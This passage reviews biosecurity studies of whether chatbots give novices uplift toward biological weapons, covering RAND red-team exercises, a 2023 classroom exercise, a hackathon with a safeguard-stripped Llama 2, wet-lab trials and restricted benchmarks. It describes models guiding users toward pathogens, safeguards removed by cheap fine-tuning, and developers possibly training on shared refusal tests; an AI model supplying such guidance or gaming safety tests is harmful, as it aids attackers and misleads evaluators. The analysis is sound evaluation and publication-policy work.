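- **Why the plans failed.** Two plans can get the same score for different reasons, as the authors acknowledge. A plan with one serious but correctable mistake might be more worrying than a plan with many, and only someone who has read both could tell.
- **Whether the result applies to other models.** Walsh wanted future researchers to name the models they test so that others can compare them. Without the names, nobody outside the project can repeat the exercise on the same chatbots or say which later models are similar.

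The transcripts would also help to show how often each chatbot refused, how often it was wrong, and whether the logs contained anything worse than the four published conversations. The researchers describe those four as among the more problematic, but readers cannot check this. The teams' own impressions are a poor substitute for the transcripts. The LLM B team in scenario 1 said it had obtained the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12 main teams.

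The report does not state whether the experts knew which plans came from teams with a chatbot. That knowledge could have biased their scores, and four of the eight experts came from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, the two organisations that supplied all the team members. There is no obvious safety reason for the omission, since disclosing whether the experts knew would not have helped an attacker.

### RAND's later work on newer models

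Other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They also argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop beginners. One of their counterexamples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

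The 2023 exercise measured uplift, while Brent and McKelvey, different authors writing in a RAND series for expert perspectives, examined whether a chatbot's instructions were correct. The two publications are therefore not enough to show that RAND changed its mind because the models improved. This difference in question also makes Brent and McKelvey's finding compatible with the null result of the trial with 153 novices, which RAND researchers later helped to reanalyse. Brent and McKelvey named their models, so other researchers can put questions to the same ones.

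RAND has also tested models without human participants, which takes far less time than an exercise that could require up to 3,600 hours from team members. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues used software to do the grading, but cautioned that they needed a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

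In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (June 2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues, including Guest, who also co-wrote the red-team report, tested seven AI agents on specialised biological tools that normally require expertise to operate. The agents managed the first steps of choosing and using the tools, which Lee and colleagues think could lower the barrier for people without that expertise. They recommend targeted tests of whether agents can do the design work itself. Their claim is narrower and more cautious than Brent and McKelvey's. The study had no internet-only group, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores.

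## Publishing an experiment openly: the 2023 academic studies of chatbots and pandemic pathogens

Two academic studies helped to start the public debate about chatbots and pandemics. Researchers working with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and SecureBio, posted both in 2023 on an open preprint server, where anyone can read papers that have not been peer reviewed. RAND could compare its chatbot teams with teams that had only the internet, but neither of these studies had an internet-only group.

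### A classroom exercise, June 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one hour of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Each group shared a computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, which was limited to 25 questions. The students could also use search engines on their own devices. They had to get the chatbots to guide them through choosing, designing and acquiring something likely to cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what each group reported afterwards.

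The chatbots named candidate pathogens, pointed the students to published laboratory methods and suggested ways around a lack of skill. They gave most of their answers freely, and one group met no refusals. The researchers thought much of the advice matched what an expert would say, though the chatbots missed a requirement that made one option harder. The students did no laboratory work and didn't have time to go through a protocol with a chatbot.

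In their methods section, Soice and colleagues call this a "qualitative classroom exercise" and say that it was not a rigorous experiment with detailed records. In the abstract, they go much further and say the results suggest that chatbots will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of planning can't support that claim, because nobody tested whether an untrained person could carry out the plan.

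### A hackathon, October 2023

The second study is about models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. In *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such training on Llama 2, which Meta had released that summer.

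The seventeen participants, all from the Boston area, ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to work out how to obtain a virus that had caused a pandemic. They questioned two models side by side and could search the web for papers that the models mentioned. One was the ordinary version of Llama 2. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a version that other developers had already retrained to ignore its safeguards, and the researchers trained it further on virology papers.

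The researchers told participants to make their pretended murderous intentions obvious. Innocent-sounding questions often got past safeguards in 2023, but even a poorly protected model would usually refuse a self-declared terrorist. The ordinary model could therefore represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the modified version could represent that future model with its safeguards removed. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

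The ordinary model almost always refused to help, while the modified one almost always tried. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The researchers questioned the modified model themselves and found that it could supply everything the participants had missed. They also report that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise its mistakes. Such a user already has some expertise, so this is weak evidence about beginners.

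The most solid finding is that removing Llama 2's safeguards cost far less than training the model. Gopal and colleagues estimate that renting the computers to train it would have cost an individual $3 million to $6 million. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, and the extra virology training about $20. This is good evidence that safeguards built into a downloadable model offer little protection, whether or not the model knows anything dangerous.

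### What the researchers withheld

Soice and colleagues mention no redactions. Their paper names the pathogens, cites the literature on producing them and describes weak points in the controls meant to stop misuse. They published because they found the results concerning and wanted others to fix the vulnerability. They considered the risk tolerable because the accessible pathogens were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone deliberately released them.

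That justification is in tension with another passage of the same paper, where the researchers calculate that releasing one of these pathogens would kill a million people in expectation, even if the chance of a pandemic were only 5%. A low chance of a pandemic is therefore not enough to make publication safe. The justification also depends on hardly anyone making an attempt because of the paper, which is plausible, but the researchers don't argue for it.

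The hackathon paper discloses less. Its main figure shows the pieces of information a person would need, each marked with a red pepper for every participant who found it, but the researchers redacted the key information. They also left out the detailed chat logs and truncated most of the quoted answers. They did name the virus, having chosen one to which most people now have some immunity. Citing conversations with virologists and other specialists, they estimated that it had about a 95% chance of failing to spread.

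Gopal and colleagues define an information hazard as harmful information that "is not readily available elsewhere". This definition is narrower than Bostrom's and excludes attention hazards. A reader with "legitimate interests" could ask the corresponding author for more chat logs, and he would decide case by case, but the paper gives no criteria for who qualifies. This was a small restricted tier, about 17 months before the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own.

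The offer also does not mention the checklist that the researchers used to score the chat logs. Esvelt wrote the checklist and his co-authors processed the logs, so the paper reports no independent grading. A reader with the logs but not the checklist would struggle to verify that one participant came "very close". The classroom exercise is even harder to check because the researchers kept no detailed records of it.

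### The missing internet-only group

The main criticism of both studies, made by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) in *Propaganda or Science*, is that neither tested what similar people could find without a chatbot. The hackathon compared two versions of a model, which measures the effect of the safeguards. Both studies could have reported the same findings even if people with only a search engine would have learned just as much in the same time, so neither could show uplift. Students in the classroom exercise could use search engines alongside the chatbots, which makes it harder to say what the chatbots contributed.

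1a3orn also questioned whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the main obstacle is laboratory work or access to materials, a chatbot could be far more informative than a search engine and still add little to the danger. A planning exercise would not settle this, even with an internet-only group for comparison.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that chatbots help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior", but they write that they do not claim chatbots provide information people could not get elsewhere. 1a3orn replied by rewriting the passage to be about Google Search, as if search engines were new, and observed that few readers would conclude that governments should ban them. The parody works because Gopal and colleagues don't say how much easier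 a chatbot makes the task, which they could have measured with a comparison group.

One of the hackathon paper's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. The author agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author also conceded that the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but said its warning about future models still stood.

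1a3orn's critique goes too far in claiming that nothing in this chain of research could have led to the conclusion that open models are fine. The modified model might have given useless answers, which would have been some reassurance about Llama 2. Both exercises could have produced evidence against the danger, although neither could establish that chatbots increased it.

### Whether the warning was premature

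Defenders of the studies argued that society sometimes has to act on weak evidence. One commenter thought the hackathon was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers prepared better evaluations, but 1a3orn doubted that the regulation would be temporary. Another commenter pointed out that a developer can't take back weights it has released.

This is a better defence of the June paper than of the October one. In June there was little public evidence, so a report of a worrying classroom exercise was useful as long as readers understood that it was a classroom exercise. By October the team was running a planned event with a prepared model and a scoring checklist. Adding a small control group that used only search engines for three hours would not have delayed the warning by much.

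The author who replied to the critique also said that the team could perhaps have made the same case without the hackathon, but thought a demonstration would be clearer to policymakers. That is a legitimate purpose, though it makes it more important to say which questions the demonstration leaves open. A SecureBio colleague, in *Public Weights?* (2023), liked several things about the paper but thought it was weakened by indecision about what it was trying to communicate.

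A commenter who also worked at SecureBio argued that people in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, and that their confidence makes more sense once critics allow for this. Outsiders could not test this defence, and the commenter admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information should be beyond reproach in everything it does publish, and should pay trusted opponents to work with it. The commenter replied that laws on nuclear secrets often rest on intelligence that the public never sees.

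### What open posting gained and risked

The team posted the hackathon paper openly in late October, and criticism followed within days. 1a3orn and others complained about the missing comparison and the virology training, and the team uploaded a revised version on 1 November. According to 1a3orn, the revision added a statement that the model had learned nothing significant from the virology papers, but no experiment to support it. Critics could spot the change because both versions were public. By mid-November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that a number of AI researchers had shared the critique.

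Anthropic's claims from the same year drew less criticism. The company had announced that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. 1a3orn called this the best evidence in the literature under review, and could object only that nobody outside the company could see the data. A company that publishes only its conclusion mostly avoids the detailed criticism that researchers invite when they publish a weak method.

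The redactions also limited scrutiny of the hackathon. Critics raised many points about the design but could not assess the scoring, and one commenter found the main figure "hilarious" because it was almost entirely blank. Redaction did have one scientific benefit. The author who replied to the critique said the team might still be able to run an internet-only group afterwards, because the paper had omitted most of the details such a group would look for.

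The main risk of open posting was an attention hazard, meaning that it could draw attention to the idea of misusing chatbots. The Decoder, an AI news outlet, covered the June paper under the headline "Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses, study finds", although nobody in the exercise had created a virus. Other coverage of chatbots and biology was just as sensational. Lentzos and colleagues quote a Vox article warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy".

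It would be very hard to find out whether either paper encouraged anyone to attempt an attack. But the researchers' own argument counts against some of their choices. If how feasible an attack seems affects people's behaviour, then announcing that one looks feasible might affect it too. Policymakers could have understood the warning without the names of the pathogens.

### The debate over open-weight models

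Soice and colleagues called for outside experts to test models before release, for developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and for universal screening of synthetic DNA orders. Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any catastrophe the model contributes to and should have to carry insurance. The premium would depend on the model's biological capabilities, and a model that could not feasibly lead to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. To set the premium, an insurer would need to know how much a model adds to the danger, which the hackathon had not measured.

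One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* said the insurance requirement amounted to a ban, and argued that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented almost all open-source software. The comparison is a little unfair, since the proposal covers only damage above a high threshold. The Decoder reported that the geneticist Nikki Teran, whom Gopal and colleagues thank for commenting on their paper, favoured keeping model weights private. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people were overstating the risks and that regulation would give a few corporations control of AI.

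Policy writers often cited the classroom exercise without its caveats. As 1a3orn documents, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited it for the claim that chatbots can provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens, but the students did not get as far as asking a chatbot to take them through a protocol. A GovAI paper on open-sourcing cited it as evidence that capable models could materially assist the development of biological weapons. The paper says in a footnote that it is not claiming existing models are too risky, but it recommends assuming that the next generation could be. *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (2023), in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, states that chatbots "have been shown to significantly reduce barriers to entry" for people who want to make dangerous pathogens, although neither exercise had shown this.

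Later researchers added the missing comparison with an internet-only group, and neither RAND's red-team exercise nor the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues found a significant advantage for chatbot users. The trial, in which few novices finished, casts doubt on the June paper's claim about people with little or no laboratory training. It has less bearing on the October paper, which was mainly a forecast about more capable models. Researchers still cite the October paper, for example in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), and its finding that a model's safeguards can be removed for a few hundred dollars did not depend on such a comparison.

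## Publishing trials of novice uplift, and what a second look at the data found

Critics' main complaint about the 2023 studies was that they had no internet-only group. Active Site, a research non-profit, included one in its trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025, and chose its main comparison before anyone entered the laboratory. It published the trial openly in February 2026, after an advisory board had weighed the risks of publication. Almost nine months later, other researchers examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and arrived at a less reassuring explanation for the same result.

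### A registered plan and harmless tasks

Before the participants started work, the team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that stores dated research plans. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Registration makes it much easier to catch researchers who switch afterwards to whichever comparison suits them.

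Hong and colleagues registered the statistical plan after the trial had begun but before they knew who was in which group. They report replacing the planned statistical test with one that works with very small numbers, and cutting the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. The team set the new mark blind and applied it to both groups, so it is unlikely to have favoured either.

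An independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers published by a US standards agency, so outsiders can check the assignments. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. By contrast, RAND's report on its red-team exercise does not make clear whether the graders knew which plans came from chatbot users.

The tasks modelled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using cells that carried no human pathogens, a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that together they did not amount to instructions for making anything dangerous. These precautions allowed them to publish exact pass marks and describe each task in detail. But Active Site's public summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*,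 acknowledges that the safe virus is generally simpler to build than some that cause disease.

### The board that authorised publication

The trial had an ethics committee to protect participants and a biosafety committee to protect people in and around the laboratory. Neither kind of committee normally considers what a stranger might do with the published results, so the team gave that job to an advisory board of ten people with expertise in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. This was an improvement on the 2023 classroom exercise, whose authors judged the risks of their own paper.

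Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. The Forum's members include the three companies whose chatbots the participants used. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over design or implementation. Their statement does not cover publication, which the board controlled.

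The funders' representatives held only two of the board's ten seats, and the team disclosed this. But Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board reached its decision, whether those representatives took part or whether the board asked for cuts. The result also made publication an easy decision, because a finding of "no significant advantage" suits companies that sell chatbots and offers little to an attacker. If the chatbots had helped a great deal, the companies' commercial interest and the safety argument would both have favoured withholding the result. A short published statement of the board's reasons would help, as would a rule that funders take no part in the decision.

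The team also published its detailed methods, against the advice in the Forum's own brief. This was the right decision because the tasks were so harmless.

### What the team released

The paper names the chatbots, describes the participants and the tasks, and gives results by group for each task. The team also released the statistical plan, the analysis code, the program that assigned people to groups and an appendix to the registration. Outsiders can use these to check whether the researchers ran the analysis they had promised.

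The paper's data statement lists only the appendix and the statistical plan. It does not mention individual results, chat transcripts, search histories or notebooks, and it doesn't explain why they were left out or how to request them. Privacy could be a good reason to withhold them, since eight weeks of someone's chat logs may well identify them. Safety could be another, because the chatbots ran without *safety classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous requests, and a few logs might contain answers that the ordinary products would refuse to give. For logs about harmless tasks, privacy seems the more serious concern.

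### The results

Four chatbot users (5.2% of their group) and five people in the other group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, so chatbot users completed the tasks about 79% as often. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

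The individual tasks looked slightly better for the chatbots:

| Task | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Growing cells was the task that came closest to showing a clear difference between the groups (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of chatbot users succeeded, against 63% of the others (p = 0.025). That is suggestive, but the team did not correct for testing several tasks, and it used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for chatbot users. Chatbot users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

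After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. They can differ because the raw ratio is based on nine successes, while the model also uses data from the other tasks and accounts for each participant's general skill. The model assumes that chatbots have similar effects on different tasks, so a reader who doubts this has reason to rely more on the raw figures.

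The team also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and chatbot users did better on 21 of them. (Active Site gives 16 of 17 in its summary.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent tests. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

The trial was too small because the team expected far more people to finish. It had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds of success. Outsiders were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were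 12% without chatbots and 27% with them.

The result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to one of the trial's senior authors in a reflection published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models.

### Back to the notebooks

The same author wondered how anyone would get through hundreds of pages of transcripts to find where the chatbots had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, did this for part of the DNA task. Participants received the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and had to work out which ones fitted together, and by what method, before assembling anything in the laboratory. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a chatbot should have been useful. Anyone who chose wrongly could not succeed, however good their laboratory technique.

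Sixty chatbot users requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 as having requested the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested the correct fragments along with others. They checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Chatbot users who... | Original coding | Coding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
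| chose the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| also chose the right method | not separated out | 29 |
| completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a correct choice | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Under the original coding, 44 people had the right materials but still failed, apparently in the lab work. The new coding lowered that number to 17. The other 27 had been trying to assemble something that could not work, 23 because of the fragments and four because of the method.

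The correction matters most for predictions about later models. A better chatbot will not help novices much if they fail because they lack hands-on skill, but the next model may fix the problem if they fail because the chatbot gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts. They also found that the 2025 models had performed much worse with poorly written prompts, which beginners are likely to write.

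### How far the new count goes

The 41% is the rate among people who chose correctly, and they may have been more careful or more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. If the 41% applied to all 60 people who requested materials, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the chatbot group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, and it covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence.

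Using the last attempt can also hide why someone first failed. A participant who chose the right fragments in week four, spoiled the experiment through a mistake in the lab and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly.

The figure of 12 of 29 covers only the chatbot group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Fourteen of the 76 internet-only participants completed the DNA task, slightly more than in the chatbot group. To find out whether chatbots made people more likely to choose the wrong fragments, researchers need the same notebook count for the internet-only group, whose members may have chosen wrongly just as often. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relied on coding that the notebooks give reason to doubt. The main result, four successes against five, is unchanged.

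Hong and colleagues had already written that the chatbots frequently produced incorrect sequences and reagents in this task, but readers could not see how many participants this had affected. The paper describes the relevant step as having "requested the correct materials", and readers could not have guessed that participants who also requested wrong ones would count as completing it. Although the trial was carefully registered and its code was public, readers could not detect this weakness without the notebooks.

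In their acknowledgements, Hong and colleagues thank Nelly Mak and Jon Sanders, two of the four people who wrote the reanalysis. To everyone's credit, people close to the trial published an awkward finding about it. But they used material that the data statement does not offer to the public, so in practice the trial had a restricted tier, with no published rule about who could have access.

Rodriguez and colleagues were able to print the solution to the fragment puzzle because the task was harmless. Future participants may find the answer online, so a repeat of the trial would need a new puzzle. There is also little safety reason left to withhold the individual results for this task. A table showing which fragments each anonymous participant used would have let any competent reader spot the coding problem in February.

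### A large effect on computer tasks

In the same month as the trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a much bigger effect with models of the same generation. Zhang, Knight and their co-authors, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using chatbots and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under one condition, usually on a single task.

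Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

A large multiple can come from a low starting accuracy. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives accuracies of 5% without chatbots and 17% with them. The 12-point gain is real, but on those figures the chatbot users still got about five in six questions wrong. (The rounded accuracies give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division.) Scale AI opens its summary by claiming that a chatbot can, in some cases, compress years of biological study into hours, which a test of question-answering can't support.

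Only two of the eight problem sets have public answers. The others include the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions with restricted access. Keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality, but here it also protected the experiment. A few participants found questions from the two public sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of these sets and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

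They were more open about safeguards, naming the main chatbots and reporting that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum advises caution about naming models with weak safeguards, but the risk was modest here because the models were no longer the newest and a survey answer does not explain how to bypass the safeguards.

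The difference in setting, a laboratory bench in one study and a computer in the other, may not fully explain the different results, because the notebooks show that many of the trial's chatbot users also failed at a step that needed no bench. Part of the reason may be that a test gives novices the question, whereas in a laboratory they have to realise that there is one to ask. In the computer study, chatbots working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that people got less out of the chatbots than they could have. Using a chatbot more may not close that gap, since heavier use in the trial did not predict success at growing cells.

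### A pilot with ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Everyone could try twice.

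On the first attempt, three of the five chatbot users finished, compared with one of the five others. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the chatbot users' favour about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four chatbot users and three others had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three chatbot users and two others.

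The staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues fairly call the results consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift. Most of the internet-only group eventually completed the task, so it was too easy to reveal much.

A table in the paper lists every participant's result on each day of each attempt. Readers can use it to catch a mistake in the text, which gives the internet-only group one success on the second attempt when the table shows two. A table like this is practical for ten people and would be quite possible for 153.

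Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should focus less on statistical significance and more on describing how people use the chatbot. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers about a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers consider such observations as important as the numbers, but the paper includes only a few anecdotes and has no data statement saying whether fuller notes are available. It reports ethics approval for the work with volunteers but no separate review of the risks of publishing.

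### Testing newer models

A trial of this kind goes out of date quickly, as four new frontier models came out while the 153 novices were at work. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, to check the benchmarks that developers run between trials. That schedule would only suit models that a company can still restrict after release. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark. Staffing was harder than funding, because a team of four had to work on the trial for more than a year.

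In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as something for the future. Developers run their own trials and summarise them in system cards. The reanalysis tested the advice of 2026 models but did not put novices back in a laboratory. Better advice makes a larger effect more likely, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to keep up. Researchers would run an occasional large trial, find the exact points where a chatbot helps or misleads people, and turn those points into a benchmark for every new model. The fragment puzzle shows that this can work, but also that anyone building the benchmark needs the transcripts and notebooks from the trial.

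## Giving approved readers the restricted data

A few outside researchers received Active Site's transcripts, with no published rule for access. A paper published in *Science* on 2 October 2025 has a much more formal arrangement, in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, now decides who may see the sensitive data. Researchers from IBBIS, Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience helped write the paper.

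### The IBBIS arrangement

The paper reports that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders, and that updated software caught more of them.

Co-author Bruce Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the screening companies first patched the vulnerability within a week or two, but the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what could go in the paper. The team consulted governments, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and got contradictory advice. James Diggans of Twist, another co-author, told a National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

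The team posted a preprint in December 2024. When it submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld. A restricted tier let the team share those details with approved scientists but not the public, whereas the toxin sequence in 2013 was kept from both. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote in the Microsoft Research blog post *When AI Meets Biology* that, to his team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

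The final public paper also restored a lot of information that the preprint lacked, according to Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and another author. For each item, the authors had asked whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what was already available. That test is sensible for a recipe or a dataset, but it can miss attention hazards.

Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the third contains the code. She thought each tier would save a malicious person some work, and that later tiers would save more.

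Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use of the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The authors based the process on the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their customers. Alexanian said they had asked "what gets you out" instead of what gets you in, so a scientist with a reason to use the data and a post at a recognisable institution should usually succeed. Someone without such a post can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

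Each approved reader signs a tailored usage agreement with non-disclosure terms. Microsoft's blog post says the arrangement allows others to replicate the work, but doesn't say how long a reader may keep the data or whether a reader who finds a mistake may publish the evidence. The second omission matters because if a critic can only announce that the result did not hold up, the public can't check either the original claim or the criticism.

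The arrangement has no end date. It provides for declassifying the material when the risk subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the data and running the programme in perpetuity. This is better than an annual grant, which a funder can decline to renew after a decision it dislikes. But IBBIS still controls access to data from a paper its technical lead co-wrote, and the blog post doesn't name the members of the committee.

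The companies that most needed the details got them earlier, in about July 2024, when the team briefed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium on the vulnerability and the fix. The consortium is an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. The restricted tier is mainly for people who want to check the results or build better screening software.

### Test sets that only some people can run

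Researchers who write benchmarks have another reason to restrict them. Language models learn from text gathered across the internet, so a model may score well on a public test because it has already seen the answers.

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known restricted example. It had 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus laboratories when Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced it in April 2025. SecureBio controls access. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI developers, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in model cards or risk frameworks. SecureBio also has contracts for government work in the United States and the EU, and grants from the Frontier Model Forum and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

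The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an AI model's results on the test, says the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. Keeping the questions out of training data may therefore be as good a reason for secrecy as preventing misuse. The report also says the full test has 279 questions, not 322, and it covers only the 107 that don't need images. SecureBio may have revised the test, but a reader comparing Beam's score with one from 2025 needs to know which questions changed. Human experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the report. Either these questions are very hard or some of the official answers are wrong, and only someone with the questions can investigate.

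By contrast, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) publicly released the multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They argued that private tests were holding back research on making models safer. The paper describes 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, though later papers count 3,668 in the release.

To make the questions safe to publish, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as a precursor or component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. Some subjects were too risky to list at all. The team deliberately added nothing on releasing a potential pandemic pathogen beyond what its questions on historical attacks covered, so the public test covers little of one of the most dangerous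 stages. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is unsafe.

The harm from a leaked test depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a knowledge test looks more dangerous than it is. Leaks are worse for a test of safeguards, because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact questions on the test while it still answers similar ones. WMDP has this weakness too when researchers use it to check *unlearning*, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, because a method might remove only the facts that the public questions cover.

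*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which SecureBio released in July 2026, tests models' safeguards with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts no matter who asks, and another 149 unless the user is a verified scientist. They should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts that a model refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

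AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can ask SecureBio for the prompts, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Marshall and colleagues offer the data behind the published scores on reasonable request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. A virologist at a public health institute might therefore qualify for the prompts but not the data. Everyone else can read the paper and a public tracker of the scores.

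Developers who receive the prompts could train their models on them, which is the risk that secrecy is meant to prevent. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this and have kept back a separate set of prompts. For example, if a model refused 95% of the shared prompts but only 60% of the hidden ones, they would have good reason to suspect that its developer had trained it on the shared prompts.

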